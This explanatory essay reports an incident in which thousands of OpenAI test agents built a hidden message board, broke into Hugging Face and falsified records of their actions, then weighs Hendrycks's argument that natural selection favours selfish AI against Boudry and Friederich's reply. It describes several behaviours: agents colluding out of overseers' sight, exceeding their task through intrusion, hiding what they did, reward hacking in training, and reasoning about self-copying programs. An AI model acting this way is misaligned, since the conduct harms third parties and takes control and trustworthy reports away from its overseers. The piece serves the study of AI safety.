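In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone, using a specified software flaw to obtain secret data that would prove it had succeeded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents departed from this plan. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

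About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a service meant for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used exposed login credentials and software flaws to break into its systems and take private data.

Many of the agents were trying to do impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

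OpenAI launched all of these agents, so their numbers did not come from the agents copying themselves. About 95 percent ran on a single research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They held back because, according to their recorded reasoning (the text a model produces as it works out what to do), they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting their answers, so the attack was largely an attempt to get around a nonexistent check.

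OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records. The disagreement matters little for comparing the agents with a swarm, since both motives served the goal of passing the test. Self-replication is not among the seven motives that Wijk and colleagues list.

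The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than these explanations. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used other AI agents to read them and could check only some of the results. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and made several errors that went unnoticed for some time.

### How the agents worked together

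The message board began without a leader. An agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, others found it and replied, and within a few hours more than 50 were posting. The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and far more computing budget left. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with it.

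The agents also made rules. An agent could ask the others to hold off on using a shared resource, or announce a plan and wait for a veto. When one agent wanted to email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed it as "social engineering", and the first agent complied. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

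Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. For example, several set up programs to send information about the scorer back to the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. The group would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain two. Some of these agents weighed the losses and gains in their reasoning first, unlike an ant that dies for its colony.

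Although the agents could plan, most of them followed the crowd, rather like ants on a trail. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that acknowledged this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Each agent that joined made joining look more acceptable to the next. A few objected, and at least one refused to take part, but Axios reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

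Running mostly on the same model also gave them shared blind spots. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning, which OpenAI also recorded. OpenAI has since begun monitoring reasoning, and says this would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The swarm in *Prey* had a similar weakness in its bacteria, but agents that can plan might correct theirs once they learned about the monitoring.

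### What outlasted the agents

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. By then, all 11 main coordinators they identified had stopped. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the service that had hosted the board.

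During the attack, techniques had spread from agent to agent in the same way. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but no other agent used it. Another independently had the same idea about five hours later, and other agents began using its mailbox. Some hours after that, an agent inspected a third mailbox and deliberately copied the design. The techniques multiplied rather than the agents, so the group could improve without any agent reproducing or dying. Insect-level machines could also pass programs to one another, but they could not judge whether a program was worth adopting before trying it.

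OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool led its staff to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 6 July the company replaced the software service, which erased the board, but agents built a new one within two days. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

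Stopping them was fairly simple because they depended on OpenAI's computers. The company ended the tests, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. These steps would not have stopped a copy running somewhere else. The incident shows that hundreds of agents able to plan can organize themselves against their instructions. But they never had to find or pay for their own computers, or replace agents that were shut down, as a self-sustaining population would.

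### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI systems could become dangerous through evolution even if they never escape. His 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants inherit the traits that caused the difference. Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet these conditions because models differ, the successful ones stay in use, and developers base new models on them.

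He then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Animals help relatives and partners who return the favor, but he doubts that advanced AI systems would have such reasons to help people. He predicts that companies and governments under pressure from rivals will adopt the most effective agents, and that these will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints" (quoted in Boudry, 2025, *The Selfish Machine*).

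In the paper *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits, and some have many more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly because people decide which dogs breed and reject those that bite. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which models to develop and release. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because people also breed fighting dogs and an army could choose the most lethal AI.

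Competition between companies need not change this. Boudry points out that airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The example works best for dangers that customers can see, such as crashes. Someone who buys an AI system may have no way of knowing that it cheats when nobody is checking.

Lewontin's conditions are enough for some evolution, but selection has to act repeatedly on accurately inherited differences to build complex adaptations. The table compares three settings by that standard.

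| | Models competing in a market | Behavior during training | Programs copying themselves without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Designs, data and methods | Ways of acting that earned a reward | The program's files |
| Accuracy | Low, since developers can change anything | High, since each step alters the same model slightly | Almost perfect |
| Source of variation | Deliberate redesign | Trial and error | Mostly deliberate changes |
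| Rounds of selection | Few | Very many | None known |
| What selection favors | What buyers and developers want | Whatever the scoring rewards | Whatever gets more copies running |

Boudry and Friederich have the better argument about the market. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which is two generations in four years. At that rate, the 768 generations that Yudkowsky gives for the spread of a gene with a 3 percent advantage would take more than 1,500 years. Buyers can exert much stronger selection pressure, so simple traits could spread sooner, but developers can also remove a trait in one step. Developers also borrow ideas from their rivals, which breaks up the separate lines of descent that selection works on.

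Training is harder to reconcile with the domestication argument. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward that made such behavior more likely. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. The overall frequency of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

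People controlled this process from start to finish and still strengthened traits they did not want, like a breeder who wants gentle dogs but picks the ones that stay quiet when he is in the room. Boudry and Friederich wrote that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations of AI systems without the designers noticing and selecting against it. OpenAI's findings show that cheating, at least, can build up unnoticed during the training of a single model.

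Agents can cheat without being selfish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were remarkably generous to one another, and OpenAI thinks this came from training that rewarded cooperation between agents. Their generosity counts against Hendrycks's prediction of selfish systems, but agents that sacrifice themselves for one another can do more harm together than agents that each look after themselves.

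Hendrycks and his two critics, Boudry and Friederich, agree about the last column of the table. The critics call this case "going feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. They accept that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AI programs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They add that intelligent programs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

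Planning would not necessarily prevent selection. Suppose 100 programs spend most of their time on other work and double in number every two weeks. One of them alters a copy so that it spends more time copying itself, and its descendants double every week. After 14 weeks there are about 12,800 ordinary programs and 16,400 descendants of the altered one. Price's equation implies that selection favors such a change whether an accident or a plan produced it, provided that the copies inherit it and it helps them multiply.

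Computers can detect and correct nearly all copying errors, so programs that made exact copies of themselves would have almost no variation for selection to act on. A program acting to preserve its goal would also have a reason to check its copies for deliberate changes. Populations would therefore be most likely to evolve if their members could copy themselves but changed their copies without checking the changes carefully.
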